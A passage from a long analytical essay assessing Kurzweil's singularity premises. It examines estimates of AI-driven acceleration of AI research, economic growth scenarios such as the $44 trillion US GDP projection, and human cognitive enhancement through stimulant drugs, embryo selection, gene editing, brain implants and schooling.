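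AI progress also depends on computing power, which coding agents do not supply. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the pace of progress is labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing power to the power 0.45. With the same computing power, 2.8 times the labour makes progress about 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55).

| Useful code per person | Output per researcher | Pace of AI progress |
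|---|---|---|
| 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.9 times |
| 12.4 times | 3.5 times | 2 times |

The top row adjusts for wordy code. In an earlier METR trial, programmers with AI help wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for comparable jobs, and eight divided by 1.8 is about 4.4. In October, Clark said that Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. If all of that code were useful, progress would be 1.9 times as fast by this calculation.

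Some of the increase in code surely doesn't reflect a real gain in productivity. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. Researchers may also write more code because it has become more fun. But code per person at Anthropic had already reached 2.5 times its old level by the end of 2025, when AI probably wrote most of it. Kwa argues that newer models aren't much wordier, so the rise from 2.5 to 8 times the old level is mostly real. His central estimate is that each researcher produces about 2.5 times as much, which by the same rule makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

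Staff surveys give higher numbers, but they are less reliable. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with working without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. In METR's trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report based partly on another staff survey, and found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Todd cites Greenblatt's estimate that the fourfold gain was really about 1.6-fold, which Todd thinks would make AI progress only 1.2 times as fast. Reasonable estimates of the speedup in spring 2026 therefore ranged from barely noticeable to nearly twofold.

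### METR's measurement of the pace

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to measure the speedup more directly, and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

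The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR considers two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

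*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident the acceleration is not explained by higher spending on training, which can also make models improve faster. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If that is right, without the extra help from AI the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times the old rate instead of 2 times. Kwa's calculation would lead us to expect roughly the same result, although he started from lines of code and METR from test scores.

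Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to keep information from other AI developers. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August risk report that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2", but admitted in the private version that the factor might plausibly exceed 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

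METR's result is the best evidence so far that the feedback Good described has begun, but it is much weaker evidence of an explosion. A laboratory that doubled its pace once and then held it steady would still be making exponential progress, on a steeper curve. An explosion requires the pace to keep rising as the models improve, and two periods are too few to tell whether it will. Even a longer series would be subject to the limits on measurement that Ord describes. However, Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

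AI companies may also be taking less time to develop each generation of models. Todd points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months after that. But companies train several models at once and sometimes hold back a finished one, so releases can come closer together even if each generation takes as long to develop as before.

### Why experts disagree about the same data

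In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, brought together researchers, forecasters and officials to discuss the automation of AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that those with strong views fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress to systems far beyond human ability, and the other slower progress that would level off while people were still better at some important tasks.

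Much of the disagreement came from different pictures of how automation works. In one, each gain in productivity helps to automate more of the work, and research becomes ten, a hundred and then a thousand times as productive. In a second, the same process could fizzle out if the extra research brought too few improvements to keep it going. A third relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about speeding up only part of a process. If AI does nine-tenths of the work instantly and people need as long as ever for the rest, research becomes ten times as fast but no faster. In the fourth, which Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie", research keeps needing new kinds of human work as AI takes over the old kinds.

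Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the dispute soon, because optimists and sceptics can each explain away the other's evidence. When they wrote, models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Sceptics could take this as a sign of limited intelligence, while optimists could blame poor software tools and expect sudden improvement once these were fixed. Optimists also expect the growing share of automated tasks to drive further automation. Sceptics reply that AI has automated the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, so rapid progress only brings research to the next obstacle sooner.

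METR's figure doesn't help much here. If AI can't speed up some fixed share of the work, twofold acceleration implies only that this share is no more than half. Higher speeds would be more informative, since tenfold acceleration would mean that the share was no more than a tenth. So the data could eventually settle part of the argument about the size of the bottleneck, although perhaps only after progress had become very fast.

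Anthropic thinks the human share of AI research is already small. It accepts that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals, and has found that human review of code is becoming a bottleneck. But it argues that great ideas are rare in AI and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It describes setting direction as a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share is 5%, Amdahl's law implies that research could become up to twenty times as fast with people still making all those decisions. This would fall well short of full recursive self-improvement, but it would fit twenty years of progress into one. The sceptics' best reply is that choosing directions could take up far more time once thousands of agents are waiting for instructions.

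### Past growth and Nordhaus's tests

Faster AI research would not immediately make the economy grow faster. Toner and colleagues point out that a system could automate AI research and still need large amounts of new data, or long periods of trial and error, before it was much use in other fields.

Economic growth has accelerated sharply before. Robin Hanson estimates that the human economy doubled about every 225,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Farming sped up growth about 250-fold, and industry about 60-fold. If another transition sped it up by a similar factor, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. A sudden acceleration therefore has precedents, but only two, and the figures for prehistory are largely guesswork. Hanson's pattern is also little help in predicting when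 the next transition will come or whether AI will cause it.

The economist Robert Gordon found that output per hour in the United States grew by about 2.8% a year between 1920 and 1970 but only 1.6% a year between 1970 and 2014, even though computers improved enormously in the later period. He argues that electricity, running water and the internal combustion engine changed daily life in ways that could happen only once. His evidence is a good reason not to assume that faster computers will bring fast economic growth, but it doesn't show that machines able to replace researchers would have equally small effects.

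Growth scenarios can be far off. *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, from the American think tank FAI, quotes the economist Arnold Kling, who considered what would happen if output per person in 2025 were more than five times its level two decades earlier. That would have required growth of more than 8% a year. FAI puts actual output per person at about $44,000 in 2005 and $70,000 today, a rise of at most 60%.

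In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed ways to check whether an economic singularity was approaching, by which he meant a sharp and continuing acceleration of growth driven by computing. He argued that this depends on how easily cheap information can replace other inputs. Suppose computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour. If firms respond by using 20% more of it relative to labour, its share of their spending rises, and the cheapest and fastest-improving input comes to dominate the economy. If they use only 5% more, its share falls, and growth depends increasingly on what computers cannot do. The same applies to consumers, who may spend a shrinking share of their income on digital goods as these get cheaper.

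Nordhaus looked for several signs that an economy was on a path to explosive growth. Productivity growth should speed up, capital goods should get cheaper at an increasing rate, and capital per unit of output should rise. Owners of capital should receive a growing share of income, and computers and software should make up a growing share of capital. He found most of these signs absent. The two shares had been rising, but so slowly that they would take about a century to reach the levels his theory required.

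The economy still looks ordinary on the available measures. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, puts labour's share of US income at 60%, so capital is far from receiving all of it. The paper describes AI's effects on the labour market as relatively muted so far, even though AI use has grown rapidly. But Nordhaus's signs would appear late, because firms have to adopt AI widely before it shows up in national statistics. Research could therefore speed up greatly inside a few laboratories while the economy still showed none of them.

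Todd suggests watching the price of renting computers, which might give an earlier signal. It had been falling by about 30% a year as chips improved, but it rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. If the value of AI workers grows faster than factories can make the chips to run them, the price should keep rising. However, the increase in early 2026 could also be due to an ordinary shortage.

### A $44 trillion economy

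In his IMF lecture, Clark said that US output could grow from $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that he admitted this sounded "very outlandish". The figure comes from the extreme scenario in the paper by Korinek and colleagues, who compare three scenarios with a baseline in which AI has no additional effect. 新智元's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the lecture, puts that baseline at $33.5 trillion in 2030 at 2025 prices, assuming 2% annual growth.

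| Scenario | US output in 2030 | Gain from AI | Average growth from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further effect of AI | $33.5 trillion | – | 2.0% |
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 8.3% | 3.7% |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 32.4% | 7.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and economic growth reaches 15.4% a year. At that rate the economy doubles in about 4.8 years (ln 2 / ln 1.154), compared with 35 years at 2%. 新智元 gives 4.5 years, which leaves out annual compounding. Nearly all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so growth would have to average about 12% a year from 2028 to 2030. No economy as rich as the United States has grown that fast for several years in peacetime. Even so, doubling every 4.8 years is only about three times as fast as the industrial era in Hanson's scheme,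 a small increase compared with those in his two earlier transitions.

新智元 misreads the paper when it attributes the $44 trillion to a singularity set off by recursive self-improvement. The paper's model cannot produce a singularity. Nearly all the extra output comes from AI doing existing work more cheaply. Faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030 in all three scenarios, because physical tasks such as experiments still hold it back. Korinek and colleagues say they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, so the true effect is probably larger. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics.

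The model also assumes the pessimistic answer to Nordhaus's question about substitution, which is that tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Its elasticity of 0.5 matches the example above, in which firms use 5% more of something that becomes 10% cheaper. If half of all tasks became free and everyone moved to the other half, output would rise fourfold and then stop rising. So even this extreme scenario describes a large one-off gain spread over some years. Continued growth at 15% would need AI to keep moving into new tasks, or to speed up research far more than the model allows.

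Korinek and colleagues say the scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, other economists expect AI to become much more capable by 2030 but US output growth to stay close to its historical trend. They see a 14% chance of exceptionally rapid progress in AI, which they think could raise growth considerably. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that about 80% of each group asked by the Forecasting Research Institute expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like that of 2026. Economists know a great deal about how slowly firms adopted earlier technologies but have no special knowledge of what AI will be able to do, so their forecasts are more useful on adoption than on AI's capabilities.

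The extreme scenario also depends on someone buying the extra output. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% in this scenario, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Workers would receive about $20.1 trillion without AI (60% of $33.5 trillion) and about $20.0 trillion in the extreme scenario (45% of $44.4 trillion). Workers as a group gain nothing, and the additional $11 trillion goes to the owners of capital.

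Wealthy owners tend to spend a smaller share of their income than workers do, and unemployed people cut back. If spending fell short, firms would have less reason to produce more, even if AI made production cheaper. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this feedback, in which job losses reduce demand and cause further job losses. Owners could make up the difference by investing their profits in data centres and power stations, and governments could tax the gains and pay them out. Without either, demand could fall far short of the $44 trillion of output that AI might make possible.

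## Drugs, embryo selection and brain implants

Kurzweil's third premise requires people to take the machines' gains into their own cognition, and the most direct way to do that is to change the brain. People already try to do this with drugs, electrodes and embryo selection. For the premise to hold, at least one of these methods must make healthy people think much better, or be improving fast enough that it soon will.

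### Drugs

Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (Ritalin) and dextroamphetamine for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and modafinil for narcolepsy. Some students and office workers take them as "smart drugs". Methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine increase the activity of dopamine and noradrenaline, two chemical messengers involved in motivation and attention. Modafinil also acts on both, but researchers have found its effects harder to determine.

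In healthy people, methylphenidate seems to help memory more than reasoning. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* cites a pooled analysis of trials that found some effect on memory but no significant improvement in attention or executive function, the ability to plan and control one's actions. *Pills or Push-Ups?* gives an effect size of 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average person ahead of about 92% of people who took a placebo. An effect that large on intelligence would be worth 21 IQ points, but according to *The impact of neuroscience on society*, the drug benefits learning mainly when people have to recall or recognise material after a delay. *Pills or Push-Ups?* also concludes that drugs work no better than sleep, exercise or computer training.

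Healthy people may gain little because they already score near the top of the standard tests. If so, a harder test might reveal a benefit. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) used the knapsack problem. The player sees 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and must find the most valuable set within a weight limit. Picking the items with the best value for their weight solves the easy puzzles but fails on the hard ones.

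Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 35 attended four sessions at least a week apart. They took 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo, one per session, in identical capsules, without knowing which they were taking. After 90 minutes they tried eight puzzles twice each, with up to four minutes per attempt.

Participants found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that. The average value of their solutions was slightly lower on the drugs, although they were trying harder. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as on the hardest ones with the placebo. Compared with the placebo, they also moved items in or out about six more times per puzzle on methylphenidate and about seven more on dextroamphetamine. Modafinil's effects on time and moves were not statistically significant.

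With all three drugs, each move added less value. The drop was as large as if the puzzles had become 1.5 points harder on a scale from 0 to 4. The first full knapsack people put together was also less like the best one, so Bowman and colleagues think the drugs made people's search more random.

On each drug, people who had gained more than average per move on the placebo tended to gain less than average, while the weaker players tended to do better than average. A drug that mainly helps weaker players would be useful, but it would not take anyone beyond the present human range. The trial covered one kind of puzzle and single doses at the high end of medical use, and forty people are few for a finding about individual differences. Other researchers need to replicate the result.

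The extra effort fits other research on motivation. *The Dark Side of "Smart Drugs"* describes work in which methylphenidate made students more interested in monotonous tasks such as mathematical exercises. A student who would otherwise have given up may learn more as a result, but no more than she would have learned from the same hours of work without the drug.

Progress in cognitive enhancement drugs shows no sign of accelerating either. Dextroamphetamine has been on sale since the 1930s, methylphenidate since the 1950s and modafinil since the 1990s. Bowman and colleagues hope their puzzle will help researchers find a drug that improves the quality of effort as well as the amount, but such a drug would start a new trend.

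### Choosing among embryos

Thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. To find them, researchers compare the DNA of large numbers of people with their test results or years of schooling. They can then calculate a polygenic score for anyone whose DNA they have read. For each variant, they multiply the number of copies a person carries (none, one or two) by its estimated effect, and add up the results. Couples who have several embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can have each one scored and transfer the highest-scoring one.

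The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is approximately

gain = selection intensity × 15 × √(variance explained ÷ 2).

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. The variance explained is the share of the differences in IQ that the polygenic score predicts. The formula divides by two because siblings have the same two parents, which makes the variance of their polygenic scores only about half that of the general population. Selection intensity is how far the best embryo's score is above the average, in standard deviations, and is about 1.54 for ten embryos.

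If a polygenic score explains 10% of the variance in IQ, the scores of siblings have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.05, or about 3.4 IQ points. The highest-scoring of ten embryos is then expected to exceed the average embryo by 1.54 × 3.4, or about 5 points.

| Embryos | Selection intensity | Gain if score explains 5% | 10% | 19% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 points | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
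| 10 | 1.54 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 11.6 |

These figures assume that the chosen embryo becomes a child. Many embryos do not implant or survive, and parents then have to use the next best. If only five of the ten could lead to a birth, the parents would in effect be choosing from five, and the gain at 10% would fall from 5.2 points to 3.9.

Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the technology of the time, close to the table's figure for five embryos and a score that explains 5%. They also tested how well scores predict height in real families whose heights were already known. Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work* reports that the sibling with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven of 28 families.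 In five others, that sibling was shorter than the family average. Seven is still better than chance because the families were large. With ten children in each, guessing would pick the tallest in about three families.

The companies now claim much more. Nucleus Genomics, an American start-up, began offering embryo comparisons in June 2025 and announced new prediction models in September 2026. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that, among ten embryos, the company expects a difference of 14.3 IQ points between the highest and lowest scores. The company expects a gain of 7.2 points from choosing the highest-scoring embryo rather than one at random, as parents would without the test.

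The formula gives almost the same answer. In a test on about 40,000 siblings, Nucleus's model explained about 19% of the variation, and the table shows that selecting among ten embryos with such a model would gain 7.1 points. So the company's arithmetic is sound, and its claim depends on the 19%. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives 4.9% for an earlier IQ score, about a quarter of Nucleus's figure. This critical essay puts the gain from ten embryos at 6 points even with an ideal predictor of the kind it considers. Independent researchers should be able to settle this by testing the model on other families.

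The siblings in the company's test were also all of European ancestry. According to *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening*, a polygenic score works best in people who resemble those in the original research, so it is likely to work less well for parents of other ancestries.

Even if the 19% figure is right, an individual family could easily be disappointed. The IQs of full siblings typically correlate at about 0.5, so they vary around their family's average with a standard deviation of about 10.6 points. The score accounts for only part of this variation. If selection added 7 points on average, roughly a quarter of the chosen children would still have IQs below the average their parents could have expected without the test.

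The American Society for Reproductive Medicine advised in December 2025 that clinics should not yet offer polygenic screening as a clinical service. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, which polices advertising on behalf of American industry, recommended that Nucleus modify or drop some of its claims. It found no adequate evidence that the company could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that Nucleus will appeal. The company was still advertising predictions of intelligence in December 2026, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*.

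Nobody has checked these predictions against children who were selected as embryos, and *Foretelling the Future* notes that most of the data on polygenic screening comes from modelling. The first children selected through Nucleus's service will turn 18 in about 2044, a year before Kurzweil's predicted date for the Singularity.

Embryo selection has improved faster than drugs, but its gains grow slowly and have a ceiling. The gain rises with the square root of the variance that the genetic score explains, so going from 5% to 19% nearly quadruples the variance explained but only doubles the gain. If genes account for half of the differences in IQ, using a perfectly accurate score to choose among ten embryos would add about 11.5 points. Choosing among a hundred would multiply that gain by only 1.6. A family could repeat the process with its grandchildren, but each round takes a human generation,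 whereas AI companies release a new model every few months.

Embryo selection also affects which child is born, without improving the mind of anyone who already exists. It could raise the average ability of people born in the future, but it is not a way for people alive today to keep up with machines.

### Editing genes

Editing an embryo's DNA could in principle go further than selection, because parents would not be limited to the gene combinations that chance gave them. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Many countries prohibit heritable editing, which makes changes that the edited person's children can inherit. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, argues that embryo editing would tighten the feedback between cultural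 and biological evolution, since people's ideas about what is desirable would directly shape the next generation's genes.

He Jiankui targeted a single gene with a large, well-understood effect. No single gene has such an effect on intelligence within the normal range. If each edit added a fifth of an IQ point, matching the 5 points from embryo selection would take 25 successful edits, with no harmful changes elsewhere in the genome.

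Editing embryos would also require more knowledge than selecting them. A variant can predict intelligence without affecting it, because people tend to inherit it together with a nearby variant that does. Such a variant is still useful for choosing between embryos, but editing it alone would not change intelligence. Better biological knowledge could solve this problem, and AI may help to supply it. No one is known to have edited an embryo to raise its intelligence.

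### People with brain implants

A brain–computer interface records the activity of brain cells and translates it into commands for a machine. Neuralink, which Musk founded in 2016, announced in November 2026 that more than 30 people had taken part in its work. Seven of them had their operations in London in the last three months of 2025, according to UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. Synchron, which threads its electrodes through a blood vessel instead of opening the skull, treated ten people in its first two trials. Paradromics is at an earlier stage. The academic BrainGate project has implanted electrodes in a small number of volunteers since 2004. Probably no more than a few hundred people have ever lived with such a device, including those implanted by Chinese and other research groups.

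Neuralink's surgical robot inserts flexible threads of electrodes into the brain. When a paralysed person tries to move, the electrodes record brain activity, which software interprets to move a cursor. The implant is still experimental, but Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that American regulators have approved a pivotal trial, the kind of study that can support an application to sell a device. Vance's *The Merge* profiles the implant's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who gained the ability to move a cursor with his mind, and also describes Musk's belief that humans and machines will become one.

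The most impressive results so far come from a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. In 2023 surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which sounds he intends, and a language model turns them into the most likely words. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, mostly without researchers present. He produced nearly two million words with it and kept a full-time job.

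He averaged 56 words per minute, compared with about six when he used a mouse that he steered by moving his head. He rated 53% of his sentences as completely correct straight away and corrected another 13%. A further 26% were mostly correct. The much-quoted accuracy of over 99% comes from a test in which he read sentences aloud from a screen at about 31 words per minute. When he mouthed the words silently, which tired him less, he reached about 50 words per minute with 96.5% accuracy.

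Earlier systems were faster but made many more mistakes. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* lists one that decoded 62 words per minute and got nearly a quarter of them wrong, and another with a median of 78 words per minute and a similar error rate. The faster system had an easier task because it chose from only 1,024 words, compared with 125,000 for the other. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* compares such speeds with 36 words per minute for typing on a smartphone and 160 for conversation.

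The biggest recent advance in speech implants has been in accuracy, which matters more to the user than a few extra words per minute. But for a healthy person, even the best speech implant would be much slower than talking, and it would require brain surgery.

### Ten bits per second

Musk argues for giving implants to healthy people because they think faster than they can communicate with computers through their fingers. He says "we have a bandwidth problem". Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, call this "the Musk illusion". They estimate that people act, perceive and think at only about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers.

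Written English carries about one bit per character, because context makes most letters easy to guess. An advanced typist working at 120 words per minute, with five characters per word, types ten characters a second, or about 10 bits per second. On the same assumptions, dividing any speed in words per minute by 12 gives the speed in bits per second.

| Means of communication | Words per minute | Word errors | Bits per second |
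|---|---|---|---|
| Card and colleagues, reading aloud | 31 | under 1% | 2.6 |
| Typing on a smartphone | 36 | – | 3.0 |
| Card and colleagues, mouthing silently | 50 | 3.5% | 4.1 |
| Card and colleagues, daily use | 56 | – | 4.7 |
| Earlier implant, 125,000 words | 62 | 24% | 5.2 |
| Earlier implant, 1,024 words | 78 | 25% | 6.5 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | – | 10 |
| Conversation | 160 | – | 13 |

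The bit rates ignore errors, and counting them would considerably lower the figures for the two earlier implants. In 2021, an implant that decoded handwriting reached only 1.5 bits per second. Speeds rose quickly until 2023 and have since levelled off. They could rise again, but these implants decode attempts to speak, so their natural limit is the speed of speech.

Musk could object that typing and talking both use muscles, which may be what slows people down. Zheng and Meister respond by citing a competition in which people study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. One record-setting competitor looked at the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at about 12 bits per second, with little need to move. The record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards works out at about 18 bits per second. If muscles were the bottleneck,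 people should take in information much faster than they act on it, but in these tasks the two rates are about the same.

The figure of 10 is only a rough average. Zheng and Meister also list estimates of 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 30 to 50 for recognising objects and 39 for speech in 17 languages. The speech estimate is three times their own figure for spoken English, mainly because it makes less allowance for how predictable language is. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, prefers about 40 for speech. By that measure, the implant in daily use would convey about 14 bits per second instead of 4.7. By either measure, the implant is about a third as fast as natural speech, at 56 words per minute against 160.

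Angle runs Paradromics, so he has a commercial reason to defend fast implants, but his main argument is good. An implant may need to record a huge amount of brain activity to find the few bits that a person means to convey, just as a police camera needs a detailed photograph to read the few characters on a number plate. More electrodes can therefore make a speech implant more accurate without making the person think faster.

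Angle also argues that people want to do more with their bodies than issue decisions. In his example, a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision, and a robot could throw the ball on command, but then the player would miss the fun. This is a strong reason to give paralysed people rich control of their limbs, and blind people real vision instead of a spoken description. Healthy people already have the experience Angle wants to restore, so the argument gives them no reason to get an implant.

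Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why recording more of the brain might not let people express more. An implant might detect a word that someone is reading silently, considering or deliberately holding back, but the word doesn't count as something they have said until they choose to say it. As implants record more, software can offer better guesses, but the user still has to spend time and attention accepting or rejecting them.

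### Adding to thought

Kurzweil expects artificial neurons in the cloud to work as additional layers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of its perceiving and reasoning. This merger would be more ambitious than using an implant as a faster keyboard, because the extra neurons would help form thoughts as well as transmit them.

The limit of 10 bits per second does not rule this out. In a typical chess position with about 30 legal moves, choosing one conveys about five bits, whether the player is a beginner or Deep Blue. Deep Blue's choice is better because of the computation behind it. A person with a larger neocortex might make much better decisions at the same pace. Zheng and Meister have a good answer to Musk's complaint about bandwidth, but their figure measures how fast people make choices, not how good those choices are.

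Another of their calculations is a bigger problem for Kurzweil. They estimate that the brain's connections could store up to 50 terabytes. Someone who absorbed 10 bits per second day and night for a hundred years would take in less than 4 gigabytes, and the genome adds less than 1 gigabyte. If that is right, the brain has roughly 10,000 times as much storage as it ever needs, so it would not need extra memory in the cloud. The estimate assumes that people absorb little information unconsciously, which is plausible but hard to prove. It also doesn't address whether additional neurons could improve reasoning.

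To add to a person's thinking, an implant would have to send information into the brain as well as read it out. Today's speech implants only read. Devices that send information in have had mixed success. Cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve, give many deaf people useful hearing. But after decades of work on implants that stimulate the retina, all the recipients remain legally blind, according to Zheng and Meister. In small trials, stimulating the brain at the right moments has also improved recall in people with epilepsy. This comes closer to adding to thought, but the volunteers already had electrodes for medical reasons, and improving a patient's memory is a long way from extending a healthy person's reasoning.

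A faster route into the brain would not be enough either. Each optic nerve can already carry up to about 100 million bits per second, a hundred times the capacity of the link Vinge imagined, but people act on only about ten bits per second. The artificial neurons would have to exchange signals with the brain's own neurons before the brain had reduced all that information to a single choice.

The corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain, contains about 200 million nerve fibres. If each carries about 10 bits per second, Zheng and Meister's estimate for a typical cortical neuron, the whole bundle carries about 2 billion bits per second. Neuralink's implant has about a thousand electrodes. Engineers would have to double that number nearly 18 times to match the number of fibres in the corpus callosum.

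For the merger to happen on schedule, the number of electrodes in brain implants would have to grow exponentially. If it doubled every year, it would reach the number needed in about 2044, just before Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the Singularity. If it doubled every two years, it would get there in about 2061. BrainGate's first volunteer received about 100 electrodes in 2004, and Neuralink's first received about a thousand in 2024, which is one doubling every six years. At that pace it would take another century. Two devices are too few to establish a trend, though, and a company could decide to add electrodes much faster.

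Kurzweil expects nanobots, not electrodes, to connect brains to computers, so he would say the slow progress of implants doesn't matter. But the third premise then depends on a technology that nobody has yet tried in a human brain.

Even with enough connections, the brain would have to learn to use them. Jiang argues that a skill such as playing the piano cannot simply be copied from one brain to another, because it depends on the player's own hands, muscles and senses. Stimulation might speed up the learning, but the pupil would still have to practise. Jiang deliberately leaves open whether facts and abstract ideas, which matter more to Kurzweil, could be written directly into the brain. A child's brain takes years to learn to use the neocortex it is born with, and nobody knows how long an adult's brain would take to learn to use a second one.

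## Writing, schooling and AI assistants

For thousands of years, people have changed how they think by learning to write, count and follow a school curriculum. AI assistants, which hundreds of millions of people already use, could be the next step. If using one counts as adding the machines' gains to one's own thinking, Kurzweil's third premise could come true without implants or nanobots.

### What reading does to the brain

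Literate adults all have a patch on the underside of the brain's left hemisphere, called the visual word form area, that responds strongly to strings of letters. It can't have evolved for reading, because writing is only about 5,000 years old and few people could read for most of that time.

In 2010, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned the brains of 63 adults from Portugal and Brazil. Ten could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 as children. *Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal* summarises their findings. In people who could read, the word area responded to script, and written sentences activated the whole left-hemisphere language network. Literacy also strengthened early visual responses and the response to speech sounds. Most of these changes appeared even in people who had learned as adults.

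Illiterate adults also tend to be poorer than literate ones, which could explain some of the differences. Studies that follow the same person over time avoid this problem. *A Systematic Review of MRI Neuroimaging for Education Research* describes an illiterate adult whose word area at first responded equally to words, faces and checkerboards. As the adult learned to read, the response to words grew steadily with reading performance. In *The emergence of the visual word form*, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) followed ten six-year-olds, scanning each child six or seven times before and during the first year of school. The word area appeared within months.

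In the 2010 study, the word area responded less to faces in literate people, and Dehaene and colleagues speculated that learning to read might impair face recognition. The children's scans are more reassuring, because the tissue that came to respond to words had mostly responded weakly to pictures of tools, and it still did after they learned to read.

Learning to read reorganises the brain without obviously enlarging it. *Why did humans surpass all other primates?* reports that men with at most four years of schooling and men with at least eight had similar numbers of neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory.

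### Schooling, IQ and cultural learning

Schooling also raises scores on intelligence tests. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and found that each additional year of school raised IQ by one to five points. Some of the studies examined pupils who got an extra year of school because the law had changed.

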